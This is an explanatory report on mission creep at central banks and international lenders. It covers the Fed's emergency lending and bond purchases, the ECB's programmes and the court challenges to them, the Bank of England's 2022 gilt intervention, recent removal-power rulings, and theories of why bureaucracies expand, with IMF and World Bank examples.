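Strictly, the ruling covers only the FTC. But dozens of other agencies have similar clauses, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove their members without cause. The Court did not define the outer limits of executive power. It expressly left open the status of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and it did not directly address officials whom agency heads appoint.

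In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining. A lower court ordered that she stay in office during her lawsuit, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court refused by five votes to four. It held that judges can review whether a president has "cause", that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before being dismissed, and that courts can keep a governor in office while the case continues.

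The majority also found the Fed's protection constitutional, although the government had not disputed it. It based this finding on the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, which had also been free of presidential control. Justice Barrett objected in dissent that the question lay outside the case and deserved more than a few paragraphs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

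The Court did not decide whether Cook did anything wrong, or whether the allegation would be cause for removal if true. It called for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job, and left the full definition for later. It also left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure, and he has. A White House letter of 5 August 2026 gave Cook 21 days to respond, according to Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook*. In October, PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that the president had set up a committee of inquiry with a hearing on 5 November. The hearing was postponed to December, and in November Cook declined through her lawyers to attend, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

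A footnote in the Cook opinion bears more directly on mission creep than either result. The Supreme Court wrote that it was upholding the Fed with its existing powers, and did not mean that Congress could give it "additional regulatory powers that are attenuated from monetary policy". The footnote doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that the Fed's independence depends on staying close to its traditional work. If later courts adopt that view, Congress would put the Fed's independence at risk by giving it tasks far from monetary policy, even though that independence is what makes the Fed attractive for those tasks.

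Dismissal is a clumsy way to enforce a mandate. Nobody accused Slaughter of exceeding the FTC's powers. The ruling leaves all those powers in place but changes who can direct their use, and a president may well want an agency to do more. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that Congress may find it hard to take the powers back, because a president who now controls them would probably veto the attempt.

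### Who could stop a central bank, and how fast?

Suppose that a central bank begins lending to favoured industries and explains that this will help to keep inflation on target.

The British government could respond fastest. If the Bank wanted the Treasury to cover possible losses, as it did in 2009, the Treasury could refuse. The 1998 Act also lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on monetary policy, but only in "extreme economic circumstances" and when the public interest requires it. Such an order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No Chancellor has yet used this power, and it would not suit a lending programme that grew a little each year very well. A government with a majority could amend the Act instead, which would normally take months.

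New Zealand's 1989 Act gave ministers a broader override. They could replace the goal of price stability with another almost at once, for up to a year, through a published order, but the override was not designed to forbid a particular instrument. They would have needed legislation for that, which can pass very quickly, as the 2023 repeal shows.

No government could order the ECB to stop, because Article 130 of the treaty forbids the bank to take instructions from governments or EU institutions and forbids them to try to influence it. The European Parliament can question the bank's president but cannot remove them. The EU's Court of Justice can annul a decision that exceeds the bank's powers, but only if someone brings a case, and the loans may be years old by the time it rules. Governments could also narrow the mandate, but changing the treaty normally requires all 27 member states to agree.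 Of the four banks, the ECB has the clearest prohibition, but anything the prohibition doesn't cover would take the longest to remedy.

Congress could restrict the Fed by passing an ordinary law, but would need two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoed it. The Fed also sets its own budget, so Congress cannot threaten to cut its funding each year, as it can with most agencies. A president acting alone would have to show cause to remove each governor. A charge of stretching the Fed's powers would at least concern a governor's official duties, unlike the allegation about Cook's private mortgage. But even the government's lawyers in the Cook case accepted that a policy disagreement is not cause, and governors accused of stretching their powers would say that they had read the statute differently. Nearly fifteen months after Trump first tried to remove her, Cook was still in office.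 Removing her would change only one of the twelve votes on the committee that sets interest rates.

Early American legislators used a cruder remedy and set delegations to expire. Congress chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States for twenty years each, so supporters of either bank had to win a new vote to keep it. Congress let the first charter run out in 1811, and President Jackson vetoed an extension of the second in 1832, so it ended in 1836. The Fed's regional banks also began with twenty-year charters, but Congress removed the time limit in 1927. Since then, anyone who wants to take powers away from the Fed has had to win a vote to do so.

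## How did central banks' powers grow during crises?

During the financial panic of 2008, the Fed could lend without asking Congress for new powers. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, added in 1932, allowed it to lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five of the seven governors had to agree that circumstances qualified, the borrower had to provide collateral, and the Fed needed evidence that the borrower could not get credit elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020), the Fed made 123 loans to ordinary businesses under this section between 1932 and 1936, worth $1.5 million in all. It did not use the section again to lend to firms outside banking until 2008.

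### The Fed lends beyond the banks

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns was close to failing, and the Fed wanted JPMorgan Chase to take it over. The deal required the Fed to take on some of Bear Stearns's troubled assets, but section 13(3) seemed to permit only loans, not purchases. The Fed created a company called Maiden Lane and lent it $29 billion to buy the assets. Legally this was a loan, but in practice the Fed had taken the assets onto its own books. In September it rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion credit line, and it later promised to buy up to $52.5 billion of AIG's assets in much the same way.

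Most of the money went through programmes open to a whole class of borrowers, such as securities dealers or companies that sell commercial paper, which is short-term debt used to cover everyday costs. Credit under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. The Fed justified the lending by arguing that the failure of these firms and markets would cut off credit to the rest of the economy, destroying jobs and pushing inflation far below the level it wanted.

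This power shrank again quite quickly. The broad programmes closed to new lending by the middle of 2010, borrowers repaid everything with interest, and the Fed earned more than $30 billion. But this doesn't show whether the Fed had stayed within its powers, since taxpayers had carried the risk. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the conditions in section 13(3) placed few limits on what the Fed did. The Fed announced size limits and end dates for its programmes, but usually revised them as circumstances changed.

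Congress restricted the Fed's emergency lending power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained*, the Fed now needs the Treasury Secretary's approval for emergency loans and must offer them to a broad class of borrowers rather than a single firm. It must also report to Congress within seven days of authorising a programme, according to the Federal Reserve, and eventually publish the borrowers' names. Some members of Congress thought these limits were too weak, and the House passed two bills to restrict the power further. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, objected that such restrictions would "essentially repeal" what remained of its ability to act in a crisis. Neither bill became law.

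### The bond purchases that stayed

The 2010 restrictions did not limit the Fed's debt purchases, where its power was growing most. Section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed buy government and agency debt in the open market, and the Fed had long used it for small, routine trades. By December 2008 it had cut its policy rate almost to zero and wanted another way to encourage spending. It bought about $1.7 trillion of mortgage securities and government debt in a first round, $600 billion of Treasury bonds in a second round that began in November 2010, and as much as $85 billion a month in a third round that ran from 2012 to 2014. Economists call such large purchases quantitative easing. The Fed tied them to its goals by saying they would lower long-term interest rates, which would raise employment and bring inflation up to 2%.

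No statute capped how many assets the Fed could buy. Labonte (2021) writes in *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* that virtually nothing limits the size of the Fed's balance sheet except its general goal of price stability. Inflation was below 2% for most of the 2010s, so that goal was a reason to buy more assets.

Congress, angry about the rescues of individual firms, restricted the power the Fed had used for them. The bond purchases drew less anger, needed no new authority and outlasted the emergency. In 2014, when borrowers finished repaying the broad emergency loans, the Fed had about $4.5 trillion in total assets.

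### Lending to companies and cities in 2020

The Fed used section 13(3) again during the pandemic. In March 2020 it reopened several of its 2008 programmes and announced two new ones to buy the bonds of ordinary companies. It later added programmes for state and local governments and for medium-sized businesses. To buy company bonds, it again lent to a company of its own, a method that Congress had not banned in 2010. The Treasury Secretary approved each programme, as the 2010 law required, and Congress provided up to $500 billion to cover losses.

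The Fed lent far less than it could have. According to Labonte, credit under section 13(3) peaked at about $197 billion in April 2020, and almost all of it went to programmes for financial markets. The programme for cities and states bought only four bonds, from two borrowers, the State of Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority. The programme for medium-sized businesses spent $16.5 billion on about 1,800 loans. The programme that bought corporate bonds and bond funds held $14.1 billion of them when it closed, and the Fed never used its programme for buying new bonds directly from companies.

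Yet companies issued a record amount of bonds that year. Labonte suggests that borrowers no longer needed the Fed because markets recovered soon after the announcements, and that the Fed's terms were less attractive than private lenders'. The promise of a buyer probably helped bring private investors back, although nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the government's other support. If the promise did help, the sums lent understate the Fed's effective control over the market.

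The limits held better in 2020 than in 2008. The Fed said publicly that it would prefer to keep all its programmes, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend the ones that relied on money from Congress, and they closed around the end of the year. Congress then prohibited the Fed from reopening the programmes for corporate bonds, cities and states, and medium-sized businesses, but the Fed could still create others. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Fed used section 13(3) to create a programme that lent to banks for up to a year. It stopped making those loans in March 2024.

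Much of the expansion in 2020 was mission push, since Congress chose to send the money through the Fed. Menand (2021), in *The Federal Reserve and the Crisis of 2020*, criticises "agency adverse possession", a term borrowed from the property-law rule that someone who openly occupies land for long enough can come to own it. On that view, each crisis measure that Congress tolerates makes the next one look more lawful. Menand proposes reforms, including a fiscal emergency fund and a national investment authority, that would leave less of this work to the central bank.

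The Fed's bond purchases were again much larger than its emergency loans. In April 2020 alone, its securities holdings grew by about $1.2 trillion. The table combines figures from Labonte, Derby's *Fed's Warsh says any balance sheet policy change won't be a surprise* (2026), and Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026).

| Date | The Fed's balance sheet |
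|---|---|
| Before the 2008 crisis | Under $1 trillion |
| Peak after the first three rounds of purchases | $4.5 trillion |
| Just before the pandemic | $4.2 trillion |
| End of 2020 | $7.4 trillion |
| Summer 2022 | About $9 trillion |
| October 2026 | About $6.8 trillion |

### The ECB's promise of 2012

The European Central Bank (ECB) made its most effective intervention without buying anything. In July 2012 investors feared that the euro would break up, and Spain was paying more than 7% to borrow for ten years. Banks in Spain and Italy also faced high borrowing costs, so firms and households there were not benefiting from the ECB's low policy rate. On 26 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said that within its mandate the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.

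In September the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme for buying unlimited amounts of troubled governments' bonds from investors. A government could qualify only if it had agreed to the conditions of a rescue programme from the other euro countries. The ECB's stated aim was to repair the transmission channel, the process by which its interest rate decisions affect the economy. It could not steer prices in Spain if fear of a euro break-up kept interest rates there high whatever it did. Spanish and Italian borrowing costs fell sharply, and the ECB has never bought any bonds under the programme.

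Peter Gauweiler, a German politician, and many others complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the programme was economic policy, which the treaties leave to governments, and a disguised way of financing them. The German court largely agreed, but before deciding, it asked the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling, which it had never done before. In *Gauweiler* (2015) the Court of Justice upheld the programme. The treaties do not define monetary policy, so the judges looked mainly at the ECB's stated objective and accepted that repairing transmission served price stability. They held that helping indebted governments was an indirect effect, which did not turn the programme into economic policy.

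Under the Court of Justice's conditions, the ECB could not announce particular purchases in advance and had to let some time pass after a new bond was sold before buying it. Investors who bought a new bond knowing that the ECB would buy it from them the next day would be middlemen for an ECB loan to the government, which Article 123 forbids. The German court accepted the ruling in 2016.

### Weiss and the German court's revolt

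The ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale in March 2015 under its Public Sector Purchase Programme, when prices in the euro area were falling slightly. By late 2019 it held about €2.1 trillion of bonds under the programme. Like the Fed, the ECB said the purchases served its goal because inflation was below target.

A group of German economists and lawyers challenged this programme too. In *Weiss* (2018) the Court of Justice again ruled for the ECB, saying that the bank had broad discretion over complex economic forecasts and that the programme was not manifestly disproportionate to its aim. The Court also pointed to safeguards against financing governments, such as dividing purchases among countries according to their shares in the ECB's capital and generally buying no more than a third of any one bond issue.

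On 5 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow this judgment, the first time it had rejected a ruling of the Court of Justice. It held by seven votes to one that both the Court of Justice and the ECB had exceeded their powers. It objected that the Court of Justice had accepted the ECB's stated aim without requiring it to weigh the programme's side effects on public debt, savers, pensions, house prices and companies that would otherwise have failed. A mandate limited to monetary policy restricts a central bank very little if the bank can describe its own measures as it likes and nobody examines their other effects. The judges did not find that the ECB had broken the ban on financing governments.

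The German court had no authority over the ECB, so it ordered the Bundesbank to stop taking part in the purchases within three months unless the ECB showed that it had weighed these effects. The ECB discussed the question at its June meeting and let the Bundesbank pass documents to the German government and parliament. In July the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and in 2021 the court rejected requests to enforce its ruling further. The purchases continued throughout, and five years of litigation led to conditions on how the ECB bought bonds and a fuller explanation of why it bought them, but no limit on the total.

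### Bank loans, the pandemic and a new promise

The ECB also lent to banks for much longer than usual. In December 2011 and February 2012 it made about €1 trillion of three-year loans. From 2014 it offered further series of loans at rates that depended on how much the banks lent to firms and households. It argued that cheap funding for banks would reach borrowers and raise inflation. Garicano (2026), in *Lessons from Europe on the Limits of Central Bank Independence*, notes that at one point banks could borrow from the ECB at −1% and deposit the money back with it at −0.5%. A bank that did this with €1 billion gained €5 million a year without risk. When journalists brought up the subsidy in 2019, Draghi acknowledged it and said that what mattered was whether the loans fulfilled monetary policy objectives.

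In March 2020, the ECB announced a programme of pandemic bond purchases of up to €750 billion, and by December it had raised the limit to €1.85 trillion. This time it let its purchases depart from countries' shares of the ECB's capital and did not apply the limit of a third of each bond issue. This relaxed two of the safeguards that the Court of Justice had relied on in *Weiss*, although that judgment concerned the earlier programme. The ECB argued that the pandemic was hitting countries unequally, so rigid shares would have prevented it from helping where monetary policy transmission was failing. It stopped adding to these holdings in March 2022, after buying about €1.7 trillion, and kept replacing at least some maturing bonds until the end of 2024.

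The ECB announced the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI) in July 2022, on the day of its first interest rate rise in eleven years. Investors were worried about how Italy would cope with higher rates. Under the TPI, the ECB can buy a country's bonds if its borrowing costs rise more than the country's own circumstances justify, with no limit set in advance. The 2012 promise had required a government to agree a rescue programme with other governments, but under the TPI the ECB's Governing Council itself judges whether a country's policies are sound enough. This change removed an outside check on the ECB's intervention. The ECB has not used the TPI so far.

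The total assets of the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries) rose from €1.5 trillion in 2007 to a peak of €8.8 trillion, then fell to about €6.4 trillion by the end of 2024. By then banks had repaid the last of the special loans, which went out of use a decade after their introduction.

### The Bank of England buys, stops and sells

On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and the price of its bonds, known as gilts, fell fast. Many pension funds had invested through funds that borrowed against gilts. As prices dropped, lenders demanded more collateral, the funds sold gilts to raise cash, and their sales pushed prices down further. The interest rate on thirty-year gilts briefly passed 5%.

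On 28 September, the Bank of England announced that it would buy long-dated gilts for thirteen working days, up to £5 billion a day, and stop on 14 October. It acted under a separate statutory objective, to protect financial stability, and presented the purchases as a remedy for a broken market rather than a change in monetary policy. The Treasury agreed to cover any losses. Thirty-year rates fell by about a percentage point on the day of the announcement.

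The Bank changed some of these terms but kept to the end date. On 10 October it doubled the daily limit to £10 billion, and the next day it began buying inflation-linked gilts as well. With three days left, the governor, Andrew Bailey, warned the funds to finish preparing for the end of the purchases, which unsettled markets. The Bank had bought £19.3 billion of gilts, out of the £65 billion that the original daily limits allowed. It started selling them in late November and had sold them all, at a profit, by 12 January 2023.

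| | ECB, 2012 promise | ECB, pandemic programme | ECB, TPI | Bank of England, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on purchases | None in advance | €750 billion, later €1.85 trillion | None in advance | £5 billion a day, later £10 billion |
| End date | None | Extended to March 2022 | None | 14 October 2022, kept |
| Outside consent | Rescue programme agreed with governments | None | None | Treasury agreed to cover losses |
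| Amount bought | Nothing | About €1.7 trillion | Nothing | £19.3 billion |
| What happened to the bonds | – | Replaced as they matured, at least in part, until the end of 2024 | – | All sold within three months of the end date |

The Bank of England made these purchases through the Asset Purchase Facility, the fund it had already used for quantitative easing. Those earlier purchases began in 2009 with a limit of £75 billion and reached £895 billion by the end of 2021. The same bank, with the same fund and the same Treasury guarantee, therefore carried out one intervention that lasted months and another that has lasted more than seventeen years, so the contrast with the European bank is not simply a matter of discipline.

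Two differences probably explain why. In 2022 the Bank was solving a specific problem, which ended once the pension funds had raised enough cash, whereas quantitative easing was a response to low inflation and had no such clear stopping point. Inflation in 2022 was also about 10%, so the purchases visibly conflicted with the Bank's main goal, which during quantitative easing had been a reason to buy more. The Bank had been about to start selling gilts to tighten monetary policy and had to delay those sales by a month.

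However, the Bank, not Parliament, chose the end date and the sale, and it might choose differently next time. It has also made part of the intervention permanent. Since January 2025 it has had a standing facility that it can open when the gilt market is in trouble, to lend to insurers, pension funds and the funds that got into difficulty in 2022.

### Garicano's diagnosis

At a conference in May 2026, Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, used the ECB's record to challenge the usual advice on central bank design. The ECB already had strong legal independence and much of what reformers such as Cochrane ask for, including a narrow mandate and a treaty ban on financing governments, but Garicano argues that its activities grew anyway. He summarizes the cause as "Narrow mandate + broad tools + self-defined transmission = unbounded scope."

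Government borrowing costs affect what banks pay for funds, which affects what firms pay for loans, which in turn affects spending and prices. Once the ECB can treat this whole chain as its transmission channel, the route by which its policy affects prices, it has a reason to manage government bond markets in the name of price stability. It can make a similar argument about the health of banks, and has made one about climate policy. Price stability remains its only primary goal, but that goal no longer rules out much.

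Garicano also counts the costs. When the ECB buys a ten-year bond, it pays by creating an overnight deposit for a bank. The public sector as a whole has then swapped fixed-rate debt for debt whose rate can change the next day. If the bond yields nothing and the policy rate rises from 0% to 4%, the central bank loses €4 a year on every €100 it bought. By Garicano's figures, in 2023 and 2024 the ECB and the German, French and Dutch central banks together lost more than €90 billion before drawing on reserves. Garicano also cites estimates that ECB support implicitly transferred 13.2% of a year's national income away from Germany, while Italy gained 8.1% and Spain 10.5%. These estimates are far less certain than the losses because they depend on the assumption that Italy and Spain would otherwise have paid much higher interest rates.

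He therefore proposes, mainly for the United States, that legislators cap the central bank's balance sheet outside crises, give every emergency programme an expiry date, and require explicit approval from Congress before the Fed buys anything other than Treasury debt. He thinks narrowing the mandate without narrowing the tools would be "meaningless".

"Unbounded" is too strong a word for what happened. The ECB bought government bonds only from investors, the courts attached conditions to those purchases, and its special loans to banks ended. But none of these limits came from the price stability goal, which supports Garicano's main point. He is less convincing when he argues that the Fed's two main goals constrain each other and so restrain it better than the ECB's single goal. The Fed's balance sheet grew about ninefold between 2007 and 2022 and the Eurosystem's about sixfold, although the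 Eurosystem's was larger relative to its economy. In a slump, low inflation and high unemployment are both reasons to buy more, so the Fed's second goal did not restrain it when restraint was needed.

### Warsh's critique and Warsh's Fed

Kevin Warsh was a Fed governor during the 2008 crisis and supported the first round of bond purchases. He disagreed with the second round, which the Fed announced in 2010 when he thought growth was strong and markets were stable, and he resigned soon afterwards. In an April 2025 lecture, *Commanding Heights*, he argued that the Fed was right to extend its reach in a panic but had a duty to retreat afterwards, and that it had stopped doing so (Warsh, 2025).

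Warsh charged that the Fed had become more like a "general-purpose agency of government" than a narrow central bank. By holding down the government's borrowing costs, the Fed had made it easier for Congress to spend. Each intervention also left the economy with more debt and more dependent on support, so the next shock required a bigger intervention. Warsh added that the Fed lost its protection from critics when inflation surged after the pandemic. Voters and politicians might have overlooked a fair amount of mission creep if prices had stayed stable.

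The argument about spending is hard to test, because Congress also spent heavily for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The Fed's balance sheet supports the claim that it did not retreat, since its holdings shrank between crises but never came close to their earlier level.

Warsh became the Fed's chair in May 2026, which gave him the chance to act on this critique. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) reported that at his first meeting, in June, he announced task forces on five subjects, including the balance sheet. At the same meeting the Fed reaffirmed its policy of keeping "ample reserves" in the banking system, and it went on buying short-term Treasury debt. APA's *Fed-Chef Warsh für "schlankere Bilanz" der Notenbank aus* (2026) reported that in July Warsh said the large balance sheet "borders on fiscal policy" and told the Senate he wanted it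 as small as practicable, though he accepted that it might have to grow in a crisis. The balance sheet stood at about $6.7 trillion at the start of July and about $6.8 trillion in late October. Warsh expects the task force's recommendations early in 2027.

The Fed's large bond holdings began as a crisis measure but have become part of how it does its ordinary job, so even a chair who wants a smaller balance sheet cannot simply sell the bonds. Before 2008, banks kept few reserves (deposits at the Fed), and the Fed steered short-term interest rates by slightly changing the amount. Its bond purchases then created enormous reserves, and it now controls rates mainly by paying interest on those reserves. Banks have come to rely on them, partly because regulators require banks to hold assets they can use at once in an emergency. If the Fed sells too many bonds, reserves run short, banks compete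 for cash and short-term rates jump. Shrinking its holdings much further would therefore require a different way of controlling rates and looser rules for banks, which critics say would make banks riskier.

Warsh has changed little about the Fed's goal. In August, with inflation at 3.7%, he reaffirmed the 2% target (Revell, 2026, *What Warsh's Jackson Hole speech signals about where interest rates are headed*). In September, the Fed voted unanimously to raise its policy rate for the first time since 2023. President Trump publicly demanded lower rates the same week (Ferguson, 2026, *Can Kevin Warsh Change the Federal Reserve?*).

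Warsh's changes could also leave outsiders with less information about the Fed. *'We have a task force for that'* (Campbell, 2026) reports that he declined to give hints about future interest rates in June. *Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces To Make Changes to Federal Reserve* (Cortright, 2026) reports that he would not commit to press conferences after every meeting, though he was still holding one in October. A Fed that says less might stray less into matters outside its mandate, but it would also be harder to monitor. So far the Fed has only reviewed itself, and a later chair can undo the results unless Congress writes them into law.

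### The central banks' defence

Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, gave the fullest recent reply to such critics in London in May 2026. In *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* (2026), she argues that low inflation was the problem in the 2010s and that large bond purchases were a way to defend price stability "from below". The crises of that decade pushed inflation down, so supporting the economy and meeting the mandate required the same policy.

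Schnabel argues that central banks showed they had not become servants of indebted governments after inflation surged in 2021. They raised interest rates sharply, although this increased governments' interest bills and caused losses on the central banks' own bonds. She says the TPI helped, because it let the ECB raise rates as far as it needed to without setting off a panic in the weaker countries' bond markets. She likens it to the Bank of England's bond purchases in September 2022, which also aimed to get a market working again without changing the course of monetary policy.

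The rate rises are strong evidence that governments did not control the ECB. They are weaker evidence on whether the ECB had widened its own control, since a bank can defend its inflation target and still acquire new instruments. Schnabel's comparison with Britain also omits a difference in design. The British intervention had a similar purpose to the TPI, but it had a daily limit and an end date, and the TPI has neither.

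Schnabel thinks public debt is the greater danger. Across advanced economies it is near its highest level since the Second World War, and ageing populations and defence spending will add to it. If governments cannot pay higher interest rates, a central bank may eventually have to choose between controlling inflation and keeping them solvent. Tighter limits on its tools would not remove that pressure. Garicano largely agrees about the debt but thinks the ECB's promises make it worse. In November 2025 the French parliament suspended a pension reform that was meant to save money, and he argues that investors reacted mildly because they expected the ECB to step in if French borrowing costs rose too far. Schnabel replies that the TPI is open only to countries with sound policies. Nobody can know how strictly the ECB would apply that condition until a large country asks for help.

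Schnabel thinks purchases that calm a panic have clear benefits, but she concedes that the case for buying bonds to stimulate the economy is weaker. The benefits tend to shrink as holdings grow, while the costs, including losses for taxpayers and visible gains for the owners of assets, have become clearer. She wants a higher bar for such purchases in future. The ECB was less restrictive in the strategy review it published in June 2025. It judged that the measures of the previous decade had served price stability and kept all of them available, including bond purchases and long-term bank loans, provided that the Governing Council finds them proportionate when it uses them.

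## Who causes mission creep?

An agency's role can grow because the agency wants a larger one, because its overseers give it more to do, or because its mandate is worded loosely enough to allow it. The Fed's emergency lending in 2020 grew largely because Congress wanted it to, while the ECB wrote the terms of its Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI) itself. Both could cite laws loose enough to permit what they did.

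### Do agencies want to grow?

The economist William Niskanen gave the classic account of bureaucratic ambition in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that officials try to make their agency's budget as large as possible, because their pay, prestige and influence tend to rise with it. They also have an advantage in bargaining with the legislature, which knows how much it values a service but not what the service costs. The agency knows both and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

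Suppose that legislators value *Q* thousand food inspections a year at 10*Q* − ½*Q*² million pounds, and that each thousand costs £6 million. The best number is 4,000 inspections, which are worth £32 million and cost £24 million. The agency instead offers 8,000 inspections for £48 million. Legislators value 8,000 inspections at £48 million too, so they are no worse off than with none, and they accept. The agency is now twice the best size, and the extra inspections have used up the whole £8 million gain.

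Niskanen's theory that officials seek larger budgets explains large budgets better than it explains mission creep, since an agency can grow without taking on new kinds of work, for example by inspecting twice as much food. The theory also fits central banks poorly, because they live on the income from their assets and rarely have to bargain with a legislature for money. Niskanen later revised it, and suggested that officials care mostly about the part of the budget they can spend as they like.

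James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, found in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often turn down new work. In Wilson's account, they value autonomy more than size. They want tasks that no rival performs and that make few enemies, and they avoid work that would divide their supporters or expose them to blame. J. Edgar Hoover kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt its agents. The bureau took on drug cases only in 1982, ten years after Hoover's death. Wilson worked from case studies, which show that such refusals happen but not how common they are.

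Daniel Carpenter's work on reputation helps explain when an agency will accept or refuse a task. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) traces three American departments between 1862 and 1928. Post Office officials tried out free mail delivery to farms, which proved so popular that Congress made it permanent. The department later won parcel delivery and savings accounts. The Interior Department had no comparable reputation for competence and gained much less. An agency that depends on its reputation has reason to seek work it will do well and avoid work that could embarrass it.

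Carpenter's history also makes it harder to separate creep from push. Congress authorised the Post Office's new services, so they were not mission creep under the strict definition. But postal officials had helped create the public demand to which Congress responded, so a legislature's consent does not prove that the idea was its own.

*Global Governance Unbound?* (2024) examines a modern case of ambition at the IMF. It argues that staff and leaders of international organisations both gain from a wider scope, because staff become more relevant and harder to supervise, and leaders make their mark. A computer analysis of 3,571 papers that IMF staff published between 2004 and 2018 found a moderate spread into subjects such as climate change and gender equality, which left less room for core subjects such as balance-of-payments problems. In recent years, countries that improved gender equality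 or suffered worse climate disasters also received larger and more frequent loans.

The papers are evidence of what interests IMF economists, who have considerable freedom to choose their topics. The loans are closer to an exercise of real control, but they are harder to interpret. For example, a country that has lost its harvest to a drought needs more foreign currency, and lending to it may simply be the IMF's old job.

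### The World Bank's growing list

The World Bank opened after the Second World War, and its early development loans paid mostly for railways, roads, ports and power plants. In 1973 its president, Robert McNamara, called for an end to extreme poverty by 2000, and the Bank moved into rural development. In the 1980s it lent in return for economic reforms. In the 1990s it added work on the environment, corruption and civil society, and member governments asked it to help with the Asian financial crisis and reconstruction in the Balkans.

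Governments asked for much of this, but the Bank supplied an argument that made their requests easier to accept. Its charter requires it to base decisions on economic considerations alone, so it presented social goals as ways to increase growth. For example, it recommended educating girls in Pakistan because of the high economic return. The argument may well be true, but like a central bank's transmission channel, it can be used to justify almost anything that is good for a society. Each new programme also gained supporters who resisted cuts, so the list of programmes seldom got shorter.

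By 2023 the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, was describing its mission in five categories with 18 subcategories, plus eight global challenges and a further layer covering gender equality, jobs and climate. *The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund Should Do Less*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes this sprawl to the changing priorities of member governments and to poor governance and weak accountability for results.

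The tension is worse when the tasks conflict. *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance* (Gutner, 2005) traces the World Bank's uneven environmental record partly to "antinomic delegation", in which governments give an organisation complex, sometimes conflicting tasks that are hard to build into its routines. Suppose governments want the Bank to finance more electricity and also to protect forests. A dam would generate electricity but flood forest. If nobody has ranked the two aims, staff must choose between them on each project, and they are likely to favour whatever their managers can count, such as loans approved.

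Gutner adds that the Bank delegates work as well as receiving it. It relies on borrowing governments to build a dam and protect a forest, and they may care about only one of those goals. Member governments that give the Bank more goals without ranking them can therefore end up with less control over what it does, because someone else then decides which goals take priority.

Since 2025 the United States, the largest shareholder, has been pushing the other way. Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the IMF of spending "disproportionate time and resources" on climate change, gender and social issues. The World Bank had a goal, due to expire in June 2026, of directing 45% of its financing to climate projects. Schonhardt's *US pushes World Bank climate target to the brink* (2026) reported that the White House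 attacked the goal in the weeks before that date, and Gabbatiss's *Q&A* (2026) reported in July that the Bank had abandoned it. By then the Bank's climate finance had reached roughly $48 billion a year, nearly double the level of five years earlier, according to the Center for Global Development's *Climate at the IMF and World Bank*. Dropping the target removes a reason to make more of these loans but does not cancel existing ones.

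In the early 2000s the United States itself pressed the World Bank to do more about the environment, and Washington still asks for additional work. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that in October Bessent credited the IMF with "getting back to basics", but in the same statement wanted it to do more on how exchange rates and state intervention distort world trade and investment. That work is arguably close to the IMF's founding purpose, but member governments tend to include their current concerns in what they call the core mission.

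### Who wanted the IMF's conditions?

The IMF's loan conditions are the best-documented case of mission push, and Babb and Buira argue that the pressure to expand them came from the US Treasury. In 1985 Treasury Secretary James Baker called on the IMF to help free up markets in borrowing countries, and in the 1990s the Treasury wanted the IMF to have the power to make those countries lift capital controls. Later conditions dealt with money laundering and terrorism, which IMF economists knew little about, so staff probably did not seek that work. Babb and Buira describe their evidence as circumstantial because they had no access to the IMF's internal discussions.

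Some of their material suggests that the staff caused mission creep instead. During the 1980s, IMF staff brought the Executive Board, which represents member governments, many proposals for "structural" conditions, which require changes to how an economy works. Directors resisted fiercely at first, especially those from developing countries. The IMF had also once needed conditions to survive. The United States blocked loans until the IMF adopted strict terms, and in 1950 the IMF lent nothing. Standard limits on deficits and credit gave it a role that its most powerful member would support.

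Pressure from above widened the tasks, but the wider conditions gave staff more discretion, and effective control over individual countries passed partly to them. Staff increasingly required "prior actions", steps that a government must take before it receives any money. The average programme had fewer than one prior action in the late 1980s and more than five in 1997–2000, and Ukraine's 1997 programme had 45. Most borrowers also missed some of their formal targets. Staff then decided whether to recommend a waiver, and the Board usually agreed.

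*IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016) examines what happened after the IMF promised to cut back on loan conditions. It draws on 55,465 conditions for 131 countries, extracted from 4,590 loan documents. The most important distinction in the data is between ends and means. A quantitative condition might limit a government's borrowing but let it choose between higher taxes and lower spending. A structural condition specifies the means, such as selling the state telephone company.

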